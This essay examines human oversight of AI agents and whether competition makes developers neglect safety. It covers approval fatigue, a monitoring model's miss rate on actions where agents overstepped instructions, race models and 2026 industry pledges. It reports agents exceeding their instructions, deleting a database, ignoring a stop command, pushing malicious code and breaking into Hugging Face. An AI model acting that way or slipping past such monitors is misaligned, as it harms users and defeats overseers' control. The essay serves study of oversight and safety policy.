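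How often people interrupt an AI agent doesn't show whether they catch dangerous actions. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already got the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but most of these interruptions look like routine management of the agent's work.

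Anthropic's estimate that a person was involved in 73% of its business customers' agent actions is probably too high. The company checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so it treats such estimates as upper limits.

Coding is also easier to supervise than most work. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works before releasing it. Checking a change to a medication record may take as much expertise as making it, and Anthropic acknowledges that its findings may not carry over to such fields. Even in coding, some agents work unattended for a long time, and a supervisor who returns after they finish can review what they did but can't prevent it. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about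 three months earlier.

Approving each action in advance should avoid that problem, but users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company warns of "approval fatigue", in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

The 93% figure alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, because most requests are harmless and a careful person should approve them. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, and each refuses 70, for an approval rate of 93%. The first refuses all five dangerous requests and 65 harmless ones she doesn't want. The second approves all five dangerous requests and refuses 70 harmless ones. Only the first is a useful safeguard, and telling them apart requires measuring how many of the dangerous requests each user refuses.

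Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by letting a second AI model do much of the approving. In "auto mode", this second model reviews potentially harmful actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or that the user didn't authorise. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks a person. In tests on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's employees, it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. But it allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions where someone had noticed a problem, so they may not represent cases that nobody noticed.

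Anthropic says that auto mode is safer than letting an agent run without checks, but may be worse than careful human approval and shouldn't replace it for high-stakes infrastructure. Nobody has published a comparable miss rate for human users, so it isn't clear how many of them meet that standard. The approving model has one advantage over a human approver, who normally sees the agent's explanations. Anthropic hides them from the model so that the agent can't persuade it to allow a bad action.

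### When supervision works

People sometimes stop AI systems from doing harm. When an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, the maintainer refused. The maintainer didn't have to decide quickly, could read the code, and had the skill to judge it and the authority to reject it.

Such conditions were missing in the failures described above. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, which left nobody time to react. The operators at Three Mile Island had time but lacked usable information, and the Air France pilots lacked practice. Summer Yue had the authority to stop her email agent, but the command she sent from her phone didn't work. Constant permission requests give users too many alarms.

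Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement. The table compares these requirements with the five conditions, using the hospital's agent as an example.

| Condition | What the hospital could do | What Article 14 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Hold each change in a queue before it reaches the live record | A way to interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt, but no minimum time to respond |
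| Usable information | Show the old entry, the new entry and the reason for the change | Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and detect problems |
| Practice | Have pharmacists correct some records themselves every week | Supervisors must be able to stay aware of automation bias, but nothing specific about keeping up skills |
| Authority to stop | Let any pharmacist halt the agent without a manager's permission | Supervisors must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output |
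| Few enough alarms | Ask for approval only when a change could cause serious harm | No specific limit |

Article 26 fills some of the gaps by requiring organisations that use these systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 also partly answers Green's objection. It describes oversight as a way to reduce risks, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as risk management, testing and record-keeping, have been met. A company therefore can't comply by assigning a supervisor and skipping the other requirements.

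Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but doesn't specify what share of its errors they must catch. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it requires two people to confirm a match separately. If each misses half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they miss a quarter. But both see the same suggestion from the system, so automation bias could easily lead them to make the same mistake.

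An organisation can measure how often its human supervisors catch errors. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. A hospital could similarly add known errors to its pharmacists' queue, with a separate check to keep them out of patients' records. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures makes operators distrust it, so the hospital should tell its pharmacists that some of the errors are tests.

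Reducing the number of requests is harder, because someone has to decide in advance which ones matter. If a person had to approve only irreversible actions, they would review about eight in every 1,000 at the rate in Anthropic's sample. That is manageable, but a program or another model would have to recognise irreversible actions correctly. Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require human approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the research on attention supports it for routine work. The argument is much weaker for rare actions that could kill someone, where a short delay usually does little harm.

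Some failures happen too fast for a person to help. For failures that unfold within seconds, such as some in nuclear reactors, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost. She concluded that nobody should build the process if engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

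## Is the handover of control inevitable?

Bainbridge concludes that nobody should build a process that engineers can't make safe, which assumes that people have a choice. Technological determinists doubt that they do. If physical constraints and economic incentives determine which technologies appear and spread, organisations will hand control to AI systems whatever anyone advises.

People who call the handover inevitable may be making any of four predictions:

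- Someone will build AI systems that can perform consequential tasks on their own.
- Organisations will use such systems widely.
- Organisations will use them for the most consequential tasks, such as running a power grid.
- Organisations will use them for those tasks without adequate safety work.

Each prediction assumes the ones above it and adds a further claim, so someone can be confident that the technology will exist and still doubt that neglect will follow. Suppose a person is 99% sure that the systems will exist, 95% sure that organisations will then use them widely, and 80% sure that this will include the most consequential tasks, but puts the chance of neglect in those tasks at 50%. Multiplying these gives about a 38% chance that all four predictions come true.

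### Tool AI and agent AI

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a way to benefit from very capable AI without giving it control. Developers could build "tools" that work out the best action and display it, leaving people to carry it out, rather than "agents" that perform the action themselves. Google Maps, for example, acts as a tool when it scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver still decides where to go.

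*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, argues that people won't settle for tools, because agents will be more profitable and more intelligent.

The argument about profit relies on Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose an AI system takes 6 seconds to prepare a change to a medication record and a pharmacist takes 54 seconds to check it. Making the system instantaneous would cut the total from 60 seconds to 54, while removing the pharmacist would make the process ten times as fast. If the system later needs only 0.6 seconds, removing the pharmacist would make the process 91 times as fast, so the relative gain from removing the person grows as the system gets faster.

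The person may also stop being useful. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, the humans' own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

The argument about intelligence is less obvious. A system that can act can choose what to learn from, for example by looking up a missing fact or running another test. Similarly, medical researchers who can stop a trial as soon as the result is clear may need far fewer patients than they would in a trial of fixed size. Branwen adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so it can do whatever a tool can, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

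Branwen was largely right about what companies would build. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, also says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. People can therefore agree that companies have this incentive even if they disagree about the danger.

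But neither of Branwen's arguments shows that organisations will skip safety work. Amdahl's law is a reason to remove slow steps, and many safeguards are fast. Branwen finds Knight Capital's losses unsurprising because a high-speed trading firm can't have many people in the loop. But an automatic stop would have prevented nearly all of the loss without noticeably slowing Knight's router.

The argument about intelligence has a similar gap, because a hospital's agent can search thousands of records, request more information and check its own calculations without permission to change a single entry. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of failures across many systems may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

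### The Mechanize argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) use the history of technology to make a broader case in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They have a commercial interest in persuading people, because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

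Barnett and colleagues infer from cases of simultaneous discovery that inventions follow quickly once the necessary conditions are in place. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for making aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

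Isolated societies also develop similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, cities built on grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

The rest of their evidence is failed attempts to suppress technologies. Catholic monarchies censored printers but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but its efforts to restrict it collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

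Barnett and colleagues reply to two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams worked about as well for nearly the same price. Cloning has no such substitute, but it would take many decades to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They expect AI to offer such advantages because a machine could, in principle, perform any task.

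They also concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". This matters for the dispute about safety because a government that requires testing before an AI system can run a power grid is regulating its use, and the essay doesn't show that such a requirement must fail.

Two of the three, Erdil and Besiroglu, had earlier been more cautious in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They thought the odds were about even that widespread automation would lead to annual economic growth above 30% by the end of the century. They thought regulation was unlikely to prevent this, but didn't rule it out. Their examples of such regulation include barring AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless people adequately supervise it.

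People who doubt that regulation can last argue that AI keeps getting cheaper to develop. They cite estimates from image recognition that every 9 to 16 months, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result. If those rates applied to a model that costs $100 million to train, training it six years later would cost between $400,000 and $4.4 million, even without cheaper chips. Governments would eventually have to watch a great many people to control who trains such models. Rules about what hospitals may let AI systems do are easier to enforce, because inspectors know where the hospitals are.

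Britain's experience with machinery shows the same difference. Parliament couldn't stop machines from leaving the country and gave up trying in the 1840s. But in 1844 it passed a law that required mill owners to fence dangerous machinery, and government inspectors could check the mills.

### How much does the history support?

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that someone will build a technology, but it isn't evidence about how people will use it. For example, Hall and Héroult both learned to make aluminium at about the same time, but we can't infer from this whether smelters would protect their workers from the fumes.

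Lists of simultaneous discoveries also leave out technologies that nobody developed for a long time. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than commonly thought, and criticises the habit of treating any pressure towards a technology as unlimited.

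The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish is also weaker than it looks. In *Technocalvinism*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. He argues that the shortage of suitable draught animals doesn't fully explain this, because people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows themselves. The essay's title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago has a commercial interest, since he co-founded a company that develops AI models to work on behalf of individual users.

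A determinist can answer that carts did reach Mexico eventually. Drago objects that a prediction with no deadline can never turn out false. He raises the same objection to the rule that nobody can suppress a technology with a decisive advantage, because its defenders can always say that a technology people gave up wasn't decisive.

The complaint is fair if determinists judge the advantage only in hindsight. They could instead estimate it in advance and see whether countries hold back, but there are few cases to test. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that hardly any past technologies could have raised economic output tenfold, as they think AI might. The closest comparisons they find are early farming and the Industrial Revolution.

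Drago also argues that Mechanize wouldn't need to recruit anyone if automation were inevitable. Barnett and colleagues claim only that someone will automate the economy, and they want to hasten it, so this argument doesn't refute them. But it highlights their belief that people can change the speed of automation, which matters for safety because testing takes time. Drago gives examples of such influence from AI: Google published the design behind today's language models when secrecy might have been more profitable, and donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return.

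The table summarises which predictions the evidence supports.

| Evidence | Prediction it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors often make the same discovery independently | Someone will build the technology | Who will use it, and for what |
| Isolated societies develop similar technologies | Someone will build it, and many societies will eventually use it | How long that takes, and which tasks it covers |
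| Bans on valuable technologies have failed | People will use it widely if it gives a large, quick advantage and has no good substitute | Whether users take precautions |
| Agents can be faster and more capable than tools | Organisations will use agents widely and will want to remove human approval, even in some consequential tasks | Whether they test agents, limit permissions and install automatic stops |

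### When competition removes the choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a more careful version of determinism in his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*. He argued that people can have real choices in the short run, while competition narrows the outcomes in the long run. Societies that adopt technologies that make them richer or stronger in war tend to defeat the others or force them to adapt. Determinism is therefore most plausible for large groups over long periods, when military or economic competition is intense and the technology strongly affects who wins.

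Japan illustrates the idea. Its rulers tightly restricted contact with foreigners for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and soon forced them to open some ports. Half a century later Japan had railways, factories and a modern navy. Its leaders could choose how to industrialise, but refusing would have left the country vulnerable to stronger powers.

These conditions don't hold equally for every consequential task. A high-speed trading firm that waits for human approval will lose its trades to faster rivals within seconds. A public hospital that keeps pharmacists in charge of medication records may spend more than it needs to, but no other hospital will quickly put it out of business. The determinist argument is therefore much stronger for trading than for medication records.

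Competition can also hurt firms that neglect safety. Knight needed about $400 million from outside investors within days of its failure, and merged with a rival the following year. Its losses came quickly and fell on the firm responsible. A careless firm might win if the harm appears late or falls mainly on outsiders. Whether competition among AI developers rewards carelessness depends on the conditions under which they compete.

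### Technologies that people held back

Grace argues that restraint is common even when a technology is valuable. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. Restraint isn't always wise. She notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. But these cases show that governments and scientists can delay technologies people badly want.

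In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers around the world to stop the most worrying kinds of experiment, and researchers appear to have complied.

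The following February, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace most of the pause with rules. Riskier experiments would need stricter containment, including bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and some experiments would remain off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It later relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by modified bacteria.

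A determinist could have predicted that this technology would spread, but its spread didn't require scientists to neglect safety. The pause lasted only about seven months. The scientists also had advantages that AI regulators lack. Few laboratories could do the work, one public body paid for much of it, and companies had little to sell yet. The case doesn't show that the rules prevented an accident, since the experiments may have been harmless.

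Supersonic airliners came into use but never spread. From 1976 Concorde, which Britain and France built together, carried about 100 passengers per flight across the Atlantic in roughly half the usual time. The US Senate had voted in 1971 to stop funding an American rival, after a campaign about its cost, noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flights over land because of their sonic booms, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Only British Airways and Air France bought Concorde, and they retired it in 2003.

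Regulation only partly explains the restraint, because Concorde also used far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets. Those jets were a good substitute for most travellers, as Barnett and colleagues' account would predict. The restraint may end, since President Trump ordered the aviation agency in June 2025 to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land.

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and none explicitly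 permitted it.

Grace finds this case notable because countries have held back from genetic modification without an explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive. Scientists have meanwhile used the same editing technique less controversially, in a treatment for sickle cell disease that British and American regulators approved in 2023. It edits the patient's own blood-forming cells, so the patient's children don't inherit the change.

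Barnett and colleagues' reply about cloning also applies to edited children. Any national advantage from them would take at least a generation to appear, so a few years of restraint don't show that restraint will last. He Jiankui's experiment also shows that a ban can work almost everywhere and still fail to stop one determined person, and how much that matters depends on the harm one person can do.

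### Can safe deployment be a good enough substitute?

None of these technologies both offered a quick, overwhelming advantage and had no substitute, so they don't refute the Mechanize argument. But that argument is about giving up a technology, while someone who objects to neglecting safety may only want people to use it more carefully.

Barnett and colleagues say that people can easily restrict a technology when an alternative works about as well for nearly the same price, which counts against the idea that neglecting safety is inevitable. The alternative to an untested agent with broad permissions is a tested agent with narrow ones. If the tested agent does 95% of the work for 5% more money, a hospital gives up little by choosing it, but if safety work doubles the price and halves what the agent can do, the temptation to skip it is much stronger. The likelihood of neglect therefore depends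 partly on how much safety work raises the price and limits the agent, which varies from task to task.

People can also reduce that cost. Drago's example is renewable energy. Governments supported solar power when it was much more expensive than coal, and it became cheaper as manufacturers gained experience. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second model approves many of the actions, is a small attempt to do the same for supervision, though it can't yet fully replace a careful person.

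### Inevitability as rhetoric

Believing that an outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examine the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, will transform society. They argue that this belief rests on assumptions that technical knowledge can't settle, such as whether technological progress will continue to accelerate. People who hold the belief have a strong reason to build AGI before their rivals do. Fisher and Severini say that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

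Long-range extrapolation can be wrong in both directions. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams used the growth in coal production to predict that technological progress would become practically infinite by 2025. A century later Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, fitted a different curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%. These failures are a reason to distrust confident forecasts for the distant future, but they don't show that AI progress is about to stop.

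In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for talk of inevitability in six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Leach read about 15 hours of testimony, sorted statements into themes and found three common assumptions: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead its development. Many of the witnesses came from technology companies.

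William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause in AI development but said he didn't think it would happen. Leach concludes that this way of thinking leads lawmakers to dismiss regulation that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it.

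The quotations show that senators and executives shared this language, but they are weak evidence that the senators got it from the executives. Booker made his remark at the first hearing, before Dally made his at the third. Blumenthal's prediction may have been an ordinary judgement about politics. To measure the influence of industry testimony, a researcher would need to know what the senators believed before they heard it.

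Blumenthal's proposals also suggest that someone can expect AI development to continue and still want to regulate it. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. Congress didn't adopt the plan.

Leach sees an inconsistency in the testimony of industry representatives, who described AI as unstoppable but also warned that anything beyond light regulation could stifle innovation. Both claims can be true if regulation would slow American companies while foreign ones carried on. But in that case lawmakers can influence how fast AI develops and where, as the representatives themselves assume when they warn against regulation.

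## Does competition force developers to neglect safety?

A developer can think safety work is worthwhile and still skip it for fear that a less careful rival will finish first. People who think neglect is inevitable often base their argument on this fear. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this kind of race. The models show the conditions under which carelessness would be a developer's best choice, but they can't predict what a particular company will do.

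### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

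A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

µ determines how much a team can gain by skipping safety precautions. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by skipping every precaution while the strongest takes them all. If µ is 10, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

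Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is short when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, at a cost of ε/*n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

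*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

More teams or more hostility therefore mean less safety. The table shows this result and the results for two other cases, one where each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and one where each team knows every team's capability. Δ is the leader's capability minus the runner-up's, and *k* = 1 + *e*(*n* − 1). Safety can't exceed 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster if µ is small | Chance of disaster if µ is large |
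|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), for µ below *en* | 0 |
| Their own capability | *x*/*k* | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*), for µ below *k* | (*k*/µ)ⁿ/(*n* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), for µ below *e* | 1 − [µ/(*e*(*n* + 1))] × [1 − (1 − *e*/µ)ⁿ⁺¹] |

With µ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
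|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages show that both hostility and extra teams can add a lot of risk, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure µ or *e* for real companies.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capability also adds risk. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by skimping on safety. When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. If hostility between teams is at its maximum, a leader that is 0.3 ahead in capability chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

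Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. If µ is 5, hostility is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take safety risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a more mixed effect of information. In their model, rival states compete less when they learn that the gap between their capabilities is wide, but cut safety drastically when they learn that it is narrow. Public information is safer than private information in the model unless a small lead in performance is very likely to decide the race.

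Both models also leave out the use of information to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

### A game between two developers

A simpler example shows when an agreement would help. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful or both are careless, each wins half the time. A careless developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. A careful winner never causes a disaster, but a careless winner causes one with probability *p*. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each side 100.

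The table shows what each choice pays on average.

| Chance that a careless winner causes a disaster | Careful, rival careful | Careless, rival careful | Careful, rival careless | Careless, rival careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any *p* | 50 | 0.8(100 − 200*p*) | 20 − 80*p* | 50 − 150*p* |
| 10% | 50 | 64 | 12 | 35 |
| 30% | 50 | 32 | −4 | 5 |
| 60% | 50 | −16 | −28 | −40 |

When *p* is 10%, each developer does better by being careless, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it persists for any *p* below 18.75%. A promise to be careful isn't enough here, even between developers who trust each other, because each gains by breaking it. Someone must enforce restraint by making carelessness less rewarding.

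At a risk of 30%, each developer does best by matching the other. This is true for any *p* between 18.75% and about 43%. A developer has no reason to cheat if it expects its rival to be careful, so it needs assurance that the rival will be. At a risk of 20%, just above the lower threshold, care is the better choice only if the developer is at least 89% sure that its rival will be careful, while at 30% it need only be about 33% sure.

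If the risk is above 43%, a developer does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. As long as both developers know how large the risk is, neither needs enforcement or assurance that the other will show restraint.

Competition among identical companies can therefore force them to be careless, allow them to be careful or make no difference, depending on what they believe about the danger. The exact thresholds depend on invented numbers, but more complex models show a similar pattern. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms keep racing if the risk is low but not if it is high.

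Disagreement about the risk can be enough to start a race. Suppose one developer puts *p* at 10% and another puts it at 30%. The first will be careless in any case. If the second realises this, it will be careless too, because it expects to gain 5 by being careless and lose 4 by being careful. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay about how people respond to safety improvements, similarly argues that the danger comes from the actor who is unusually unworried and presses ahead, so safety research can be valuable simply because it gives everyone a similar picture of the risk.

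The game includes only the developers' own losses. If a disaster would also cause the public a loss of 10,000, a 10% chance of it imposes an expected loss of 1,000 on outsiders, in pursuit of a prize of 100. Two developers could correctly agree that carelessness served their own interests.

### When safer technology leads to more risk

Making AI safer can make a race between developers more dangerous. Suppose that *p* is 25% and the two developers trust each other to be careful, so there is no disaster. Researchers then find a way to reduce *p* to 15%, and everyone learns about it. Each developer is now better off being careless, whatever the other does, so both become careless and the chance of a disaster rises from zero to 15%. If both had already been careless, the same discovery would have reduced the risk from 25% to 15%.

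Making a technology safer can lead developers to take more risks with it, which economists call risk compensation. Dafoe, whose account of determinism emphasised military and economic competition, later examined this effect with Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. They found that when states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer reduces the risk less than expected or even increases it. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents an interactive version of a related model. It describes a case in which every company learns of a safety breakthrough, but the systems they deploy some years later are just as risky as before.

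Stafford and his co-authors also examined how a state behaves when it falls behind a rival. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is far less capable, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the trailing state is willing to cut corners on safety, and the shared risk falls once it has caught up. This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a narrower lead always makes the leader less careful.

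*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and people also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. These results suggest that participants' decisions depended on more than a fixed attitude to risk. However, playing a game is very different from running a company, where lawyers, employees and customers also influence decisions.

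A race can also reduce safety even if no developer cuts any tests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe only while its capability stays below the level its developer knows how to handle. If a new generation of AI systems arrives every six months instead of every twelve, researchers have half as long to study each one, so they learn less about each level of capability before developers move on to the next. A company could then do all the safety work anyone knows how to do and still be less prepared than it would have been in a slower race.

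### Anthropic's conditional pledge

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits the models' main assumption, that developers adjust their caution in response to their rivals. In February the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading developer in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly when everyone's capability is public, because its safety level is proportional to its lead.

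A company with this policy could still be careful if its rivals were, as a developer in the middle range of the two-player game would be. The earlier pledge would have made sense above 43%, where being careful is the better choice whatever rivals do. It would also have made sense for a company willing to lose the race on principle, a motive these models don't include.

But Anthropic hasn't behaved quite as the models would predict. In November it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. A company that cared only about winning would have been very reluctant to give up that much time without a matching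 commitment from its rivals.

### Beliefs and assurances

In July 2026, employees of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models published *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,171 signatories wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

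One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It matters most in the middle range of the game, where two developers might both prefer restraint but each doubts the other. The statement can't resolve that doubt on its own, because most signatories don't decide what their companies do. It is better evidence that people inside these companies feel the pressure described in the models.

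Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed going further on 12 September. He wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their dangers. He said he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. In terms of the game, Amodei had raised his estimate of *p*, which made him more interested in restraint, as the game predicts.

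He proposed that developers first let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Developers' internal AI models are often more capable than the ones the public can see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a longer lag between the two makes breaking an agreement more attractive, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. An evaluator inside the company could notice the breach much sooner.

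The risk of exposure can also make carelessness less profitable. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers that ignore safety may be found out, in which case customers reject their products and they earn nothing. In the two-player game, a careless developer facing a careful rival earns 64 when the risk of disaster is 10%. If the same rule applied there, and evaluators had more than a 22% chance of exposing the careless developer before release, it would earn more on average by being careful. This works only if evaluators can publish their findings and customers care about them.

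### How rivals replied

*From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and accepted the proposal for evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also praised Amodei's essay. These replies are hard to reconcile with the assumption that rivals see each other's success as a disaster. They are much closer to the middle range of the game, where each developer is willing to be careful if the others are.

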